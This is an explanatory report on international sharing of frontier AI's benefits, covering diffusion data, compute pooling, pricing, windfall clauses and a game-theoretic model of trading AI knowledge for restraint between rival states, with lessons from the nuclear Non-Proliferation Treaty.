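# International sharing of frontier AI's benefits: options, motives and obstacles

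## What is AI benefit sharing, and would markets spread the benefits anyway?

International AI benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to the economic and social gains from artificial intelligence. This definition comes from *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Groups with very different views have called for such efforts. The United Nations' AI Advisory Body wants them to promote development, while officials in the Trump administration want American AI in emerging markets to counter rivals' influence there. OpenAI's charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle.

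The 2025 report has eight authors, from the Centre, Oxford, the Brookings Institution, the United Nations and a Canadian law school. It grew out of a paper that three of them presented at a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. That paper, *Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing* (Manning, Dennis and Clare, 2024), sorted the possible approaches into three kinds. Neither work contains an experiment. The authors classify proposals, weigh their advantages and drawbacks, and draw on evidence from economics and from precedents such as vaccine funding, so their conclusions are judgements about the options.

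A state or company could share the resources used to build AI, such as computing power, data and skilled people. It could widen access to finished systems through apps, paid APIs or models that anyone can download. Or it could share money from company profits or tax revenue.

Some supporters of benefit sharing want faster and more inclusive growth in low- and middle-income countries, defined in the report as those with a national income per person of $14,005 or less in 2023. Some want those countries to have technological self-determination, the capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to their own values and interests. Dennis and colleagues call both motives altruistic because they aim at the recipients' welfare. The states that host the leading AI companies, chiefly the US and China, may also share benefits to win partners, customers or cooperation on safety.

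### Growth, and who gets it

Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and 590 million still will in 2030 if conditions improve at the pace Dennis and colleagues cite. AI could help by raising productivity and improving public services, but economists disagree about how much. Daron Acemoglu expects a modest effect on growth, while Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh think it worth planning for automation that transforms growth within a decade. The case for sharing concerns where the gains go, so it does not depend on which of them is right.

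One worry is that AI's benefits will go to rich countries, which already have the computers, connections and trained workers that AI needs. Another is that they will go to the owners of capital, because when a machine takes over a job, the income from that work passes from the worker to the machine's owner. Dennis and colleagues cite American research in which industries and regions that adopted more industrial robots became more productive while the workers' share of income shrank. This evidence comes from one rich country and an older technology, so it shows only that productivity gains can bypass workers. The problem is harder to solve internationally. A government can tax the winners from automation at home and compensate the losers, but no tax system covers both owners in California and displaced workers in Bangladesh.

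Many poorer countries have also grown by doing labour-intensive work more cheaply than anyone else, and AI that does that work for less would erode their advantage. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2021 that automation could reverse the gains developing countries had made from half a century of joining the world economy.

Recent figures make the danger look less immediate. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (August 2026) put the share of existing jobs at risk of automation by generative AI at 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries, against 14.2% in high-income ones. But generative AI mostly produces text, speech and code, so the estimate has little bearing on factory work, where the cheap-labour advantage has mattered most. A national average can also hide concentrated losses, because even if a country has few exposed jobs, most of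 them could be in the call centres and back offices that earn its foreign currency.

### Dependence on other people's systems

The self-determination motive starts from two observations in the 2025 report: competence with AI may become a large part of economic and national power, and most advanced development happens in the US, China, the EU and the UK. Other countries may come to run critical functions on foreign-owned systems. A health ministry in that position would depend on a company whose rules it did not choose and which it could hardly regulate, and the company's home government might use that dependence as leverage.

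The implied remedy is to help countries build their own skills and systems, for instance with subsidised computing power and training. How far they need to go is disputed. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* argues that developing countries do not need to build giant all-purpose models, but must adapt imported AI tools to local languages and institutions. It also argues that they should avoid deeper dependence on any single supplier. Being able to change suppliers and alter what it buys gives a country a weaker kind of self-determination than making everything at home, but costs far less.

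The two altruistic motives can conflict here. Adopting cheap foreign AI that is already available may be a country's quickest route to growth, but it may also leave the country's own developers without customers.

### Does everyone have a claim to benefit?

Both motives assume that somebody ought to care how the gains are distributed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue for this in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*. (Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would bear any such duty.) The paper begins with two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, kept the obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations to protect their business, while women and babies died whom the tool might have saved. In 1959, by contrast, Volvo let every other carmaker use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties.

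Their "Central Claim" is that everyone is morally entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing directly to it. They give five arguments for this: people have human rights to essential goods; human potential is wasted when only a few benefit; it is unfair for life chances to depend on place of birth; every inventor draws on a common stock of learning, the "global tree of knowledge"; and global economic institutions are unjust.

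The human-rights argument starts from the premise that people have rights to the essentials of a minimally decent life, such as food, health care and schooling, and that others have duties to help those who lack them. If a technology is the only way or the best feasible way to meet such a right, as a medicine might be in an epidemic or a mobile network after an earthquake, the right extends to that technology. An urgent enough need then overrides the owner's exclusive control. On one common view of human rights, the duty to provide the technology falls on states first. Where states fail, the duty passes to whoever can help, which may be the company that controls the technology.

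Gabriel and Kasirzadeh grant that the objections to the human rights argument have some weight. Most ordinary uses of AI may not yet be necessary for meeting human rights, so the argument applies fully only if AI becomes far more important, or if being the "best feasible" way to meet those rights is enough. It is also unclear whether companies, rather than governments, owe the duty. And once a person's basic needs are met, human rights give that person no further claim to a share. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore call the support strong but conditional, and rely on their other four arguments for a claim that extends beyond basic needs. Even then, they leave open how much each person is owed. They accept that inventors may deserve more than others, but reject a right to keep all of the benefit.

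They also allow any mechanism, so ordinary sales would satisfy the claim wherever price did not limit use. But they require that a person actually be able to enjoy the benefit, and a chatbot that is legally available to someone without electricity fails that test.

### Are markets already doing the job?

If AI spreads quickly on its own, a programme to spread it is redundant. Dennis and colleagues take this objection seriously, and in early 2025 they had good evidence for it. Users in more than 150 countries had downloaded models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. The price of using leading models through an API (a paid connection to a model on its developer's servers) was falling fast. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most of the world.

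Their evidence on the other side was about income and infrastructure. They defined moderate monthly API use as sending a million tokens (fragments of words) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and getting a million back. This cost about $18, or about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. A ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. About a third of humanity had no reliable internet access.

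Much better data on actual use has appeared since. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share of working-age people who use AI tools in 147 economies. It draws on anonymised records of activity on Microsoft products, adjusted for differences in access to devices, and finds that use rises strongly with GDP. Microsoft now publishes these estimates regularly. The figures below for 2025 come from its *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026), those for early 2026 from its *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026), and the latest from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

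| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, and the gap has grown in percentage points. But use grew at nearly the same rate in both groups over the whole period, by about 26% in the North and about 24% in the South. Because the South started from a lower base, keeping pace at this rate does not let it catch up. The averages also hide wide differences between countries. Use is 64.3% in Singapore and 33.0% in the US, despite its AI companies, while an earlier edition, Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, put some of the least developed countries below 10%.

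The numbers should be read with some caution. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that its coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China is thin. Its reporting period also shrank from six months to three in 2026, which may affect comparisons between years. More importantly, it counts anyone who used a generative AI product in that period, so a student who makes one free query counts the same as an engineer who uses it all day. Gaps between countries in heavy or commercial use could be larger. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reports that about 23% of formal firms in India say they use some form of AI, compared with 43% in the US, and that the gap is larger for advanced applications.

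Internet access explains much of what remains. In November 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technologies, estimated that 76% of people use the internet, up from 74% a year before, which leaves 2 billion offline (ITU, 2026). In high-income countries 93% of people use it, compared with 32% in low-income ones. Lack of signal is a small part of the problem, since 97% of people live within reach of at least a 3G network. Cost and lack of equipment matter more. Only 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone, and in the least developed countries a basic mobile data plan typically costs 6.1% of average income, three times the international target.

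Compared with early-2025 API prices, that last figure suggests that the main constraint is shifting from the price of AI to connectivity. If the price of the $18 bundle fell by 90%, it would equal less than 2% of Ethiopia's monthly GDP per person, well below the typical cost of a data plan in similarly poor countries. Cheaper models help people who are already connected but do very little for everyone else. World Bank economists reached a similar view in October 2026, arguing that cloud services have made powerful tools cheaper and easier to get, and that the harder problem is whether countries have the electricity, connectivity, skills and organised data to use them.

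Download counts should be discounted in the same way, because they don't measure how many people use a model, and someone has to supply the chips to run it even when the model is free. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of the world's data-centre capacity. Only 5% of the region's data centres are fit for AI, and about 900 million people there are offline.

The objection that markets would spread the benefits anyway is largely right about the price and availability of AI tools for people who have an internet connection, a device and a widely spoken language. A subsidy for them would mostly pay for what competition is already delivering. The objection is wrong about the poorest countries, where internet access is growing from a very low level, and it looks weak for small languages. Microsoft found lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages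 have little digital text, even after adjusting for GDP and internet access. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that markets have historically under-served such places, and that useful applications for them may have to be developed with the people concerned.

The objection also doesn't address two of the original worries. Even if every adult used AI daily, the profits could still go to shareholders in a few countries. And if they all used systems from the same few foreign companies, the market would have spread AI while deepening the dependence that advocates of self-determination fear.

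## What could be shared, and how would each form work?

Who gains first depends on whether a government or company shares resources, access or money. Shared chips help a country's own AI developers, cheaper subscriptions help people who are already online, and cash can help a farmer who has no electricity.

### Sharing the resources for building AI

The most expensive resource is compute, meaning the chips and data-centre capacity needed to train and run AI systems. Dennis and colleagues put the cost of training compute at about $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A few countries hold most of the world's compute. Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the US share of AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%.

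Several states could buy compute together and divide the time on it. The usual model is CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member states pay roughly according to national income and run machines that none of them would build alone. Europe already shares supercomputers in a similar way through EuroHPC. A 2024 amendment to EuroHPC's rules created "AI Factories", which adapt those publicly owned machines for AI training and offer them to European users, according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The US and Britain have their own public schemes, but Dennis and colleagues point out that almost all such programmes are in high-income countries, so they may widen the gap between richer and poorer countries.

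CERN is an imperfect guide for sharing computing power because every member can use a published physics result, whereas an hour of chip time that goes to a Kenyan hospital is unavailable to a Brazilian university. *Compute as Power* (Connerly, 2026), an account of a conference at Duke University, lists what an international pool would have to settle: who may join, what each member contributes, how to allocate time, which uses come first and who resolves disputes. Without clear rules, the largest contributors could dictate the terms. The World Economic Forum (2026) notes that building at scale lowers unit costs but can concentrate the risk of breakdowns and cyberattacks.

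Proposals for pooling differ in who would benefit. The Paris Peace Forum's blueprint is for "AI bridge powers", mid-sized economies that could together develop models to compete with the leading ones. That might free Canada or France from dependence on American systems, but it would do little directly for Malawi. A 2025 workshop described in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* considered an alliance that would buy compute jointly, modelled on Gavi, which uses donors' money to buy vaccines for poorer countries. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Equitable Compute Cooperation and the Role of the G20* in September 2026. Three weeks earlier, the G20 (2026) had issued its own AI Prosperity Objectives, which open with productivity, competitiveness and adoption among its members.

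India is building a national pool of AI chips and plans to provide more than 38,000 of them as public infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). An Indian official has also proposed a platform called Maitri for sharing AI resources. Connerly puts India's commitment to AI, including shared compute and training, at $1.3 billion. For comparison, Dennis and colleagues cite a forecast that a single training run at a leading company could use $1 billion worth of compute by 2027. A public pool of this size could adapt and run existing models and train smaller ones, but it could not keep up with the leading companies.

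A donor can also pay for developers in poorer countries to use existing machines. Cloud credits require no construction, and the donor can adjust them as needs change, but can also withdraw them. Donated chips stay with the recipient, who then has to find electricity, cooling and engineers for hardware that soon becomes outdated. According to *Unlocking AI Capacity in Low-and Middle-Income Countries (LMICs)* (2025), a brief from T20, the think-tank network that advises the G20, most of these countries start with donor-supported cloud computing, and calls for domestic infrastructure grow as their use of AI matures.

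Domestic data centres are unlikely to pay for themselves through exports. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modelled trade in compute across 85 countries. Chips make up most of the cost and sell at world prices, so the cost of producing compute differs between countries by only 12–20%. Modest problems with regulation, finance or trust can cancel out the advantage of cheap electricity. The main benefit to a country of running its own machines is control, and the same figures imply that this does not cost enormously more than buying compute abroad, provided that the country can raise the money and keep the machines busy.

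Chips are of little use without people who know how to work with them. Dennis and colleagues suggest paying for university partnerships, training centres and research grants. They cite as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical cooperation projects, which help its members use nuclear energy. But training alone can end up subsidising richer countries if the people trained move there. Only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India were reportedly still there in 2022, and top researchers at leading companies can earn more than $1 million a year. A talent programme therefore needs to create jobs as well as courses. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 included an innovation lab for local businesses in the $1 billion digital package they announced for Kenya in 2024.

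Data is much cheaper to share, because copying it costs almost nothing. Aya, a project by the company Cohere, for example, collected and released text in dozens of under-represented languages. A public data trust would also pay the people who supply the data, by licensing its collection to AI developers for a percentage of the revenue from the models they built with it. But the largest known training sets contain more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 128 million books, and companies closely guard their most valuable data. Open data is therefore more useful for adapting a model to a neglected language than for training a rival to the leading systems.

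The resources are also much less useful separately than together. A laboratory needs chips to use a published training method and engineers to run a donated cluster. Dennis and colleagues conclude that meaningful sharing may require donors to coordinate several resources, which raises the cost and the number of parties who have to agree.

### Sharing access to finished systems

Most people will benefit from AI without building it, so a simpler approach is to make existing systems cheaper to use. Research into more efficient chips and software reduces the cost of running trained models, known as inference. Developers already have strong commercial reasons to fund this research, so public money might add little.

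Open-weight models go further, since anyone can download, run and modify them. The developer pays for training, and users pay only for their own computing. India's national programme relies on such models for local applications. But *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a report for the United Nations University, emphasises that a free licence does not make a model usable. No AI system has yet received the international certificate for "digital public goods", meaning open technology that serves development goals. The report recommends a public strategy for supplying the compute to develop, adapt and run such systems, which again raises the question of who pays for chips.

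Governments could subsidise use directly, as donors already do for vaccines through Gavi. A subsidy can target particular users, such as clinics or schools, but a government would probably favour models made by its own companies. Export finance is explicitly meant to help those companies. A state bank lends money or guarantees a loan so that a foreign customer can buy the country's products. The sums for AI have been tiny. The US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million in financing for purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023.

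Pricing by country needs no donor. Netflix and Microsoft charge less in some poorer markets because the lower price attracts enough extra customers that they earn more overall. In January 2025 the leading AI subscriptions still cost the same everywhere. A year of ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month, cost $240. That was about 21% of the highest national income per person in the World Bank's low-income group, $1,145, and a larger share in every poorer country.

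Dennis and colleagues doubted that companies would cut prices much in poorer countries. Some leading developers were losing money and may already have been selling below cost to attract users. Customers in rich countries could also get the lower price by using a virtual private network to disguise their location.

OpenAI has since begun to price by country. In August 2025 it launched ChatGPT Go in India for 399 rupees a month, then about $4.60, and a few months later it offered Indian users a free year. When it brought the plan to the US in January 2026, it charged $8. A year at the original Indian price costs about $55, or 5% of an income of $1,145. Go is cheaper than Plus partly because it is more limited, but the Indian and American prices are for the same plan.

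This weakens the case for paying companies to offer discounts, at least in large markets where they compete for users. It is less reassuring for small, poor countries. A company has much less reason to design a cheap plan for Burundi than for India, whose hundreds of millions of internet users may one day pay more.

### Sharing the money

Money is the most flexible thing to share. Recipients can spend it on AI, roads, vaccines or food, so it may be worth more to them than AI services of the same monetary value. It also reaches people the other two approaches miss.

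The best-known proposal for companies is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues put forward in 2019. A company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever passed an extreme threshold, such as a sizeable fraction of the world's economic output. Companies might agree to this early on, because a company that will probably never reach the threshold gives up little by signing and gains some goodwill. Shareholders would have a strong reason to resist once the profits arrived, so Dennis and colleagues think that companies would be more likely to pay if the pledge were legally binding from the start.

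The obligation could rise in steps, like an income tax. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the world's annual output is $100 trillion and that one company makes a profit of $2 trillion:

| Part of the profit | As a share of world output | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $100 billion | Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $9 billion |
| $1 trillion to $2 trillion | 1% to 2% | 20% | $200 billion |

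The company would owe $209 billion, a little over 10% of its profit and close to the roughly $212 billion that the OECD's main donor countries gave in official aid in 2024. A company with a profit of $100 billion, which would be among the largest in the world today, would owe nothing. The clause is insurance against an extraordinary concentration of wealth, and it provides no money for clinics or internet connections until profits reach that scale.

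OpenAI once had a structure with a similar purpose. From 2019 it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors, and anything above the cap was to go to the non-profit that controlled the company. By January 2025 OpenAI was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investors, and it did so in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of appointments to the company's board. It also received about 26% of the shares, then worth around $130 billion, and a right to more if the company's value rose far enough. The foundation said it would spend an initial $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's risks.

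For benefit sharing, the new arrangement is better if OpenAI does moderately well and worse if it does extraordinarily well. The non-profit foundation has a valuable asset now, whereas under the cap it might have waited decades and received nothing. But it would have received every dollar above the cap, and now most of that gain goes to other shareholders. Neither structure reserved anything for poorer countries. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a status that lets directors weigh the public interest against shareholders' returns but doesn't oblige them to give any profits away.

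Governments can raise money more reliably because they can tax. The simplest plan is for the US and other countries with profitable AI companies to tax the gains and increase their aid budgets, using existing institutions. A global fund would instead combine contributions from several governments and companies. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes setting up AI development funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. It cites as a precedent the Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects in developing countries. A joint fund saves each donor from designing its own programme and may seem fairer to recipients, but it still depends on donors being willing to contribute.

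Another option is for a public body to buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. Dennis and colleagues adapt this idea from a proposal for national "AI Growth Bonds". Its attraction is that the payments would tend to grow with the need for them. If AI moved a large part of the world's income from workers to shareholders, the fund would receive some of that income as a shareholder. If AI fell short of expectations, the fund would earn less, but there would also be less disruption to compensate for. The drawback is that someone has to buy the shares at today's prices, with money that could pay for schools or power lines immediately.

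Any of these schemes would also need a rule for who receives the money. Equal payments to every state would amount to far more per person in Tuvalu than in India, while equal payments per person would ignore differences in need. Direct transfers to individuals bypass corrupt or obstructive governments, but on a large scale they would let outsiders decide how to distribute resources within another country.

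### Would anyone pay?

The record of foreign aid gives little reason to expect generosity. A long-standing UN target is for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, but only five of 31 OECD donors exceeded it in 2023, and only four did in 2024. In 2025 the US, historically the largest donor, closed its main aid agency. Most forms of benefit sharing require people to act against their immediate interests, whether by paying more tax, accepting lower profits or giving up scarce chips.

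Promises between states are also hard to enforce. If a country plans its health service around promised AI access and the promise is broken, it has no court comparable to those that hear citizens' contract disputes. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) calls on the G7 countries to establish enforceable guarantees of access to compute, data, models and platforms. Those guarantees would require the G7 countries to agree to bind themselves, so they would face the same enforcement problem.

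The objection is weaker against forms of sharing that do not rely on continued goodwill. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and a fund that already owns shares does not need a new vote every year. Companies keep pricing by country because it is profitable. Aid budgets, cloud credits and promises about future windfalls depend much more on goodwill.

Dennis and colleagues accept that ambitious schemes face serious obstacles, and propose starting with projects that are worthwhile regardless. Governments could fund digital infrastructure, such as fibre-optic cables and mobile towers, which has value even if AI proves less useful than expected. Governments and AI companies could also support narrow applications for health, farming and education, which are harder to misuse than general-purpose models. Donors could offer prizes or promise in advance to buy a successful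 product, so that they pay only for results. Small projects would also let participants build trust before attempting anything larger.

Some funders have begun putting money into sharing AI's benefits. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, governments, foundations and companies launched Current AI, a partnership for public-interest AI, with an initial $400 million. In November 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a $1 billion initiative for AI projects in Africa. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced $50 million in funding, technology and support to bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda. That is about $50,000 per clinic. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a $3 billion global fund to build basic AI capacity in developing countries.

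These sums have been announced, but not necessarily spent. Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Financing the AI Triad* that large commitments with unclear governance and poor coordination could deepen global inequality instead of building lasting capacity in poorer countries. The sums are also better suited to paying for the narrow applications than for the infrastructure. The International Telecommunication Union estimated in 2025 that connecting everyone to the internet by 2030 would cost between $2.6 trillion and $2.8 trillion, roughly 900 times the fund that Guterres wants. Cables and towers may be the least controversial thing to share, but they are among the most expensive, and an AI tool for a rural clinic is of little use without them.

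## Can shared benefits buy restraint from other states?

A government that would not give away AI's benefits might still trade them for something it wants. Dennis and colleagues describe four things that a frontier AI state (one that hosts the companies with the most advanced general-purpose models) could hope to gain in return.

Sharing AI's benefits could encourage more states to adopt safety standards. Every country is safer if all of them test dangerous systems, but each may do better by ignoring the rules and letting its own companies move faster. Making access to AI conditional on compliance would give states a reason to comply. Sharing could also reduce racing, since a state that expects a share of the gains has less reason to cut corners to come first. It can protect the country that shares, too. Cyberattacks and epidemics cross borders, so a rich country benefits when its neighbours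 have AI that helps to stop them. The US already gives other governments, including China's, tracking data that helps prevent satellite collisions. Finally, a country that offers access to AI can gain customers, diplomatic support and help in keeping technology from a rival.

This last motive is the easiest to see in practice. Dennis and colleagues cited the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, a 2024 Biden administration project that pledged $100 million for training and access in developing countries. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a more commercial programme, the American AI Exports Program, which offers federal financing and diplomatic help to groups of companies that sell complete packages of American chips, models and applications abroad. Dennis and colleagues' Chinese example was the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, which lists "shared benefits" among its principles.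 China has since built on it, proposing a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai in July 2025.

Both governments use these programmes to win partners, but neither programme requires partners to give up their own AI research. The programmes also depend on the US-China rivalry. Minnich (2025) points out in *Trump, U.S.-China competition, and the future of technology transfer* that a lasting deal between Washington and Beijing would give both less reason to trade technology for political support from poorer countries. The agreement that would do the most to slow an AI race could therefore reduce what other countries are offered.

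### The nuclear precedent

The usual model for trading benefits for restraint comes from nuclear technology. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed sharing its civilian uses under international supervision, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened four years later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the idea into a bargain, in which states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and would receive help with peaceful uses of the technology in return. Five states that already had nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being.

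Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA checks, known as safeguards, which must not hamper their economic or technological development. In return, Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information".

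According to *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the US and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 on a ban on transferring weapons technology, and had not planned to offer shared benefits in return. Countries without the bomb objected to a permanent division into haves and have-nots. Several of them were advanced enough to build one within a decade, so the superpowers needed their signatures and rewrote the draft to include such benefits.

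### A bargain that enforces itself

No court could make the nuclear powers keep their side of the bargain. In a working paper marked as preliminary, Stafford and Trager examine when two states competing over AI would keep a similar bargain purely out of self-interest.

Their mathematical model has two states, a leader and a laggard, each with some number of units of "basic" AI knowledge. In every period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce one new unit and may also cause an accident that harms both states. The race ends when one state reaches "transformative AI", which happens at some unknown level of knowledge. From then on, the winner receives a benefit every period and the loser suffers a loss.

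Under the proposed deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older unit of knowledge, so the gap between them stays constant. The laggard receives tested technology and in return gives up its chance of reaching transformative AI first. If the leader withholds a unit or the laggard starts its own research, the deal ends permanently and both states race.

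In the paper's main numerical example, research costs 1 per period and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. Each discovery by the leading state has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. A unit of knowledge earns 0.9 per period, which goes entirely to the leader if only the leader has it and is split equally if both states do. Each state that does research imposes an expected accident loss of 0.25 per period on itself and the same on its rival. After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. Both states value a payoff in the next period at 95% of the same payoff now.

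Without a deal, even a laggard with no hope of winning does research. A discovery earns it 0.45 per period from the next period onwards, which is worth 0.45 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 8.55 today. A 40% chance of that is worth 3.42, while research reduces its payoff by only 1.25, including its own accident losses. The values below, found by solving the model's equations with these settings, help show whether a deal can offer both sides something better.

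| Gap in units | Laggard keeps the deal | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader withholds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 26.8 | 23.7 | Laggard defects |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 26.8 | 26.0 | Both cooperate |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 26.8 | 27.3 | Leader defects |

Each figure is the expected value of all future gains and losses, excluding income from knowledge the state already has. The leader's figures apply just after it has made a discovery, when it is most tempted to keep everything to itself. At a gap of 1, the laggard has a good enough chance of overtaking that it won't give up the race. At a gap of 3 or more, the leader is so unlikely to lose that it prefers to keep its discoveries and accept a race. Both gain from the deal only at a gap of 2. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

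The deal depends on high stakes. If the penalty for losing is 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept a deal however far behind it was, but the leader has too little to fear and never shares. If the value of basic AI is low enough, a distant laggard drops out without being offered anything, and if it is very high, there is no deal, whatever the gap.

Real countries are hard to place in the model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American AI systems about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, but nobody knows how many of the model's units that is. The implication for most low- and middle-income countries is clearer, and discouraging. A state with no prospect of building frontier AI has no threat to give up in exchange for benefits, so a leader would have reason to offer it benefits for restraint only if its research might cause serious accidents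 elsewhere.

### Why money may not hold the deal together

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stop. The laggard would then learn nothing while the leader moved ahead, and as the gap grew, the leader would have less to fear from a race and would pay less. Eventually it could stop paying, because the laggard would be too far behind to bother racing. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before the gap gets that wide. The leader will foresee that and stop paying even earlier, and the same reasoning repeats until there is no deal to begin with. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

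Shared knowledge avoids both problems because it preserves the laggard's ability to resume racing. But Stafford and Trager also find cases where payments work, including some where only payments do. Payments tend to fail when basic discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about sharing money. In its model, sharing a large enough part of the winner's prize, for example through a windfall clause, removes the winner-takes-all incentive to race. But the winner must hand over the money after winning, when the losers cannot make it pay. Prize-sharing might work between companies under one legal system, but it faces the problem that Stafford and Trager identify when the parties are states.

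They mention in a footnote that the leader could instead compensate the laggard by letting it use the technology, for example through an API, but they do not analyse this. Such access would presumably work more like cash than like shared knowledge, because a country that uses a foreign model through an API gets the benefits but learns little about how to build one, and the supplier can cut it off. If that is right, many of the easiest benefits to share, such as cheap subscriptions and cloud credits, are poorly suited to a bargain with a serious rival. Training engineers or explaining methods would suit it better, but governments are much more reluctant to do either.

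The model has only two players and leaves out war, sabotage and third countries. It assumes that technology the leader has already tested is safe in the laggard's hands. In the basic version, each side can also see what the other is doing. In two variations one side cannot, and deals still survive in some cases. The hardest assumption to accept may be that the laggard weighs losing like any other harm. A government that expects its rival's transformative AI to threaten its survival would want a share of control over the technology, and would probably not be satisfied with a supply of older discoveries.

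### Did the nuclear bargain work?

About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager attribute this partly to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to American promises to defend allies. But several studies suggest that sharing civilian nuclear technology also had a downside.

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to begin weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) studied only "sensitive" assistance, such as plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, and found that recipients were more likely to acquire weapons. That finding does not show that ordinary reactors make countries more likely to acquire weapons. Robert Brown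 and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) examined the IAEA's own technical projects and linked help with the nuclear fuel cycle to weapons programmes.

Fuhrmann also found that treaty members were less likely to start a programme. All these results are correlations, and they may overstate both the harm done by nuclear help and the effectiveness of the treaty. Governments that secretly want a bomb have good reason to ask for help, and those with no interest in one lose little by joining the treaty.

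Rebecca Davis Gibbons argued in 2020 that nuclear help persuaded some countries to join non-proliferation agreements. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers began to require recipients to join such agreements. This suggests that help secures restraint when suppliers agree to withhold it from countries that refuse to join.

Dane Swango (2014) denies that the treaty was a trade. He argues that the US did not commit itself to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons, and was willing to help some that did not join the treaty. Yet he also records that non-aligned states and the superpowers' allies insisted on getting something in return. Both can be true, because the states that renounced weapons may have thought they had a bargain when the US did not. A vaguely worded AI agreement could create the same misunderstanding.

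Access to nuclear technology was only part of why states without weapons accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, stresses the security guarantees that reassured these states, and argues that arms control rarely succeeds when it limits the powerful. The superpowers also needed their own reasons to want a treaty. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. One of them contrasts the treaty with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control that the Soviet Union rejected as a way to lock in American dominance. On this view, the later treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to limit the number of nuclear-armed states. The US and China have no comparable shared understanding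 about AI.

AI also differs from nuclear technology. Hatz notes the common objections that AI has uses throughout the economy, is harder to detect and comes largely from private companies. The first may be the most serious for a bargain. A nuclear power station is a separate object from a bomb, and inspectors can measure the uranium that goes into the station. The same AI model can help a student with homework and a hacker with an attack, so sharing the peaceful uses while withholding the others is much harder.

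### When sharing makes the race worse

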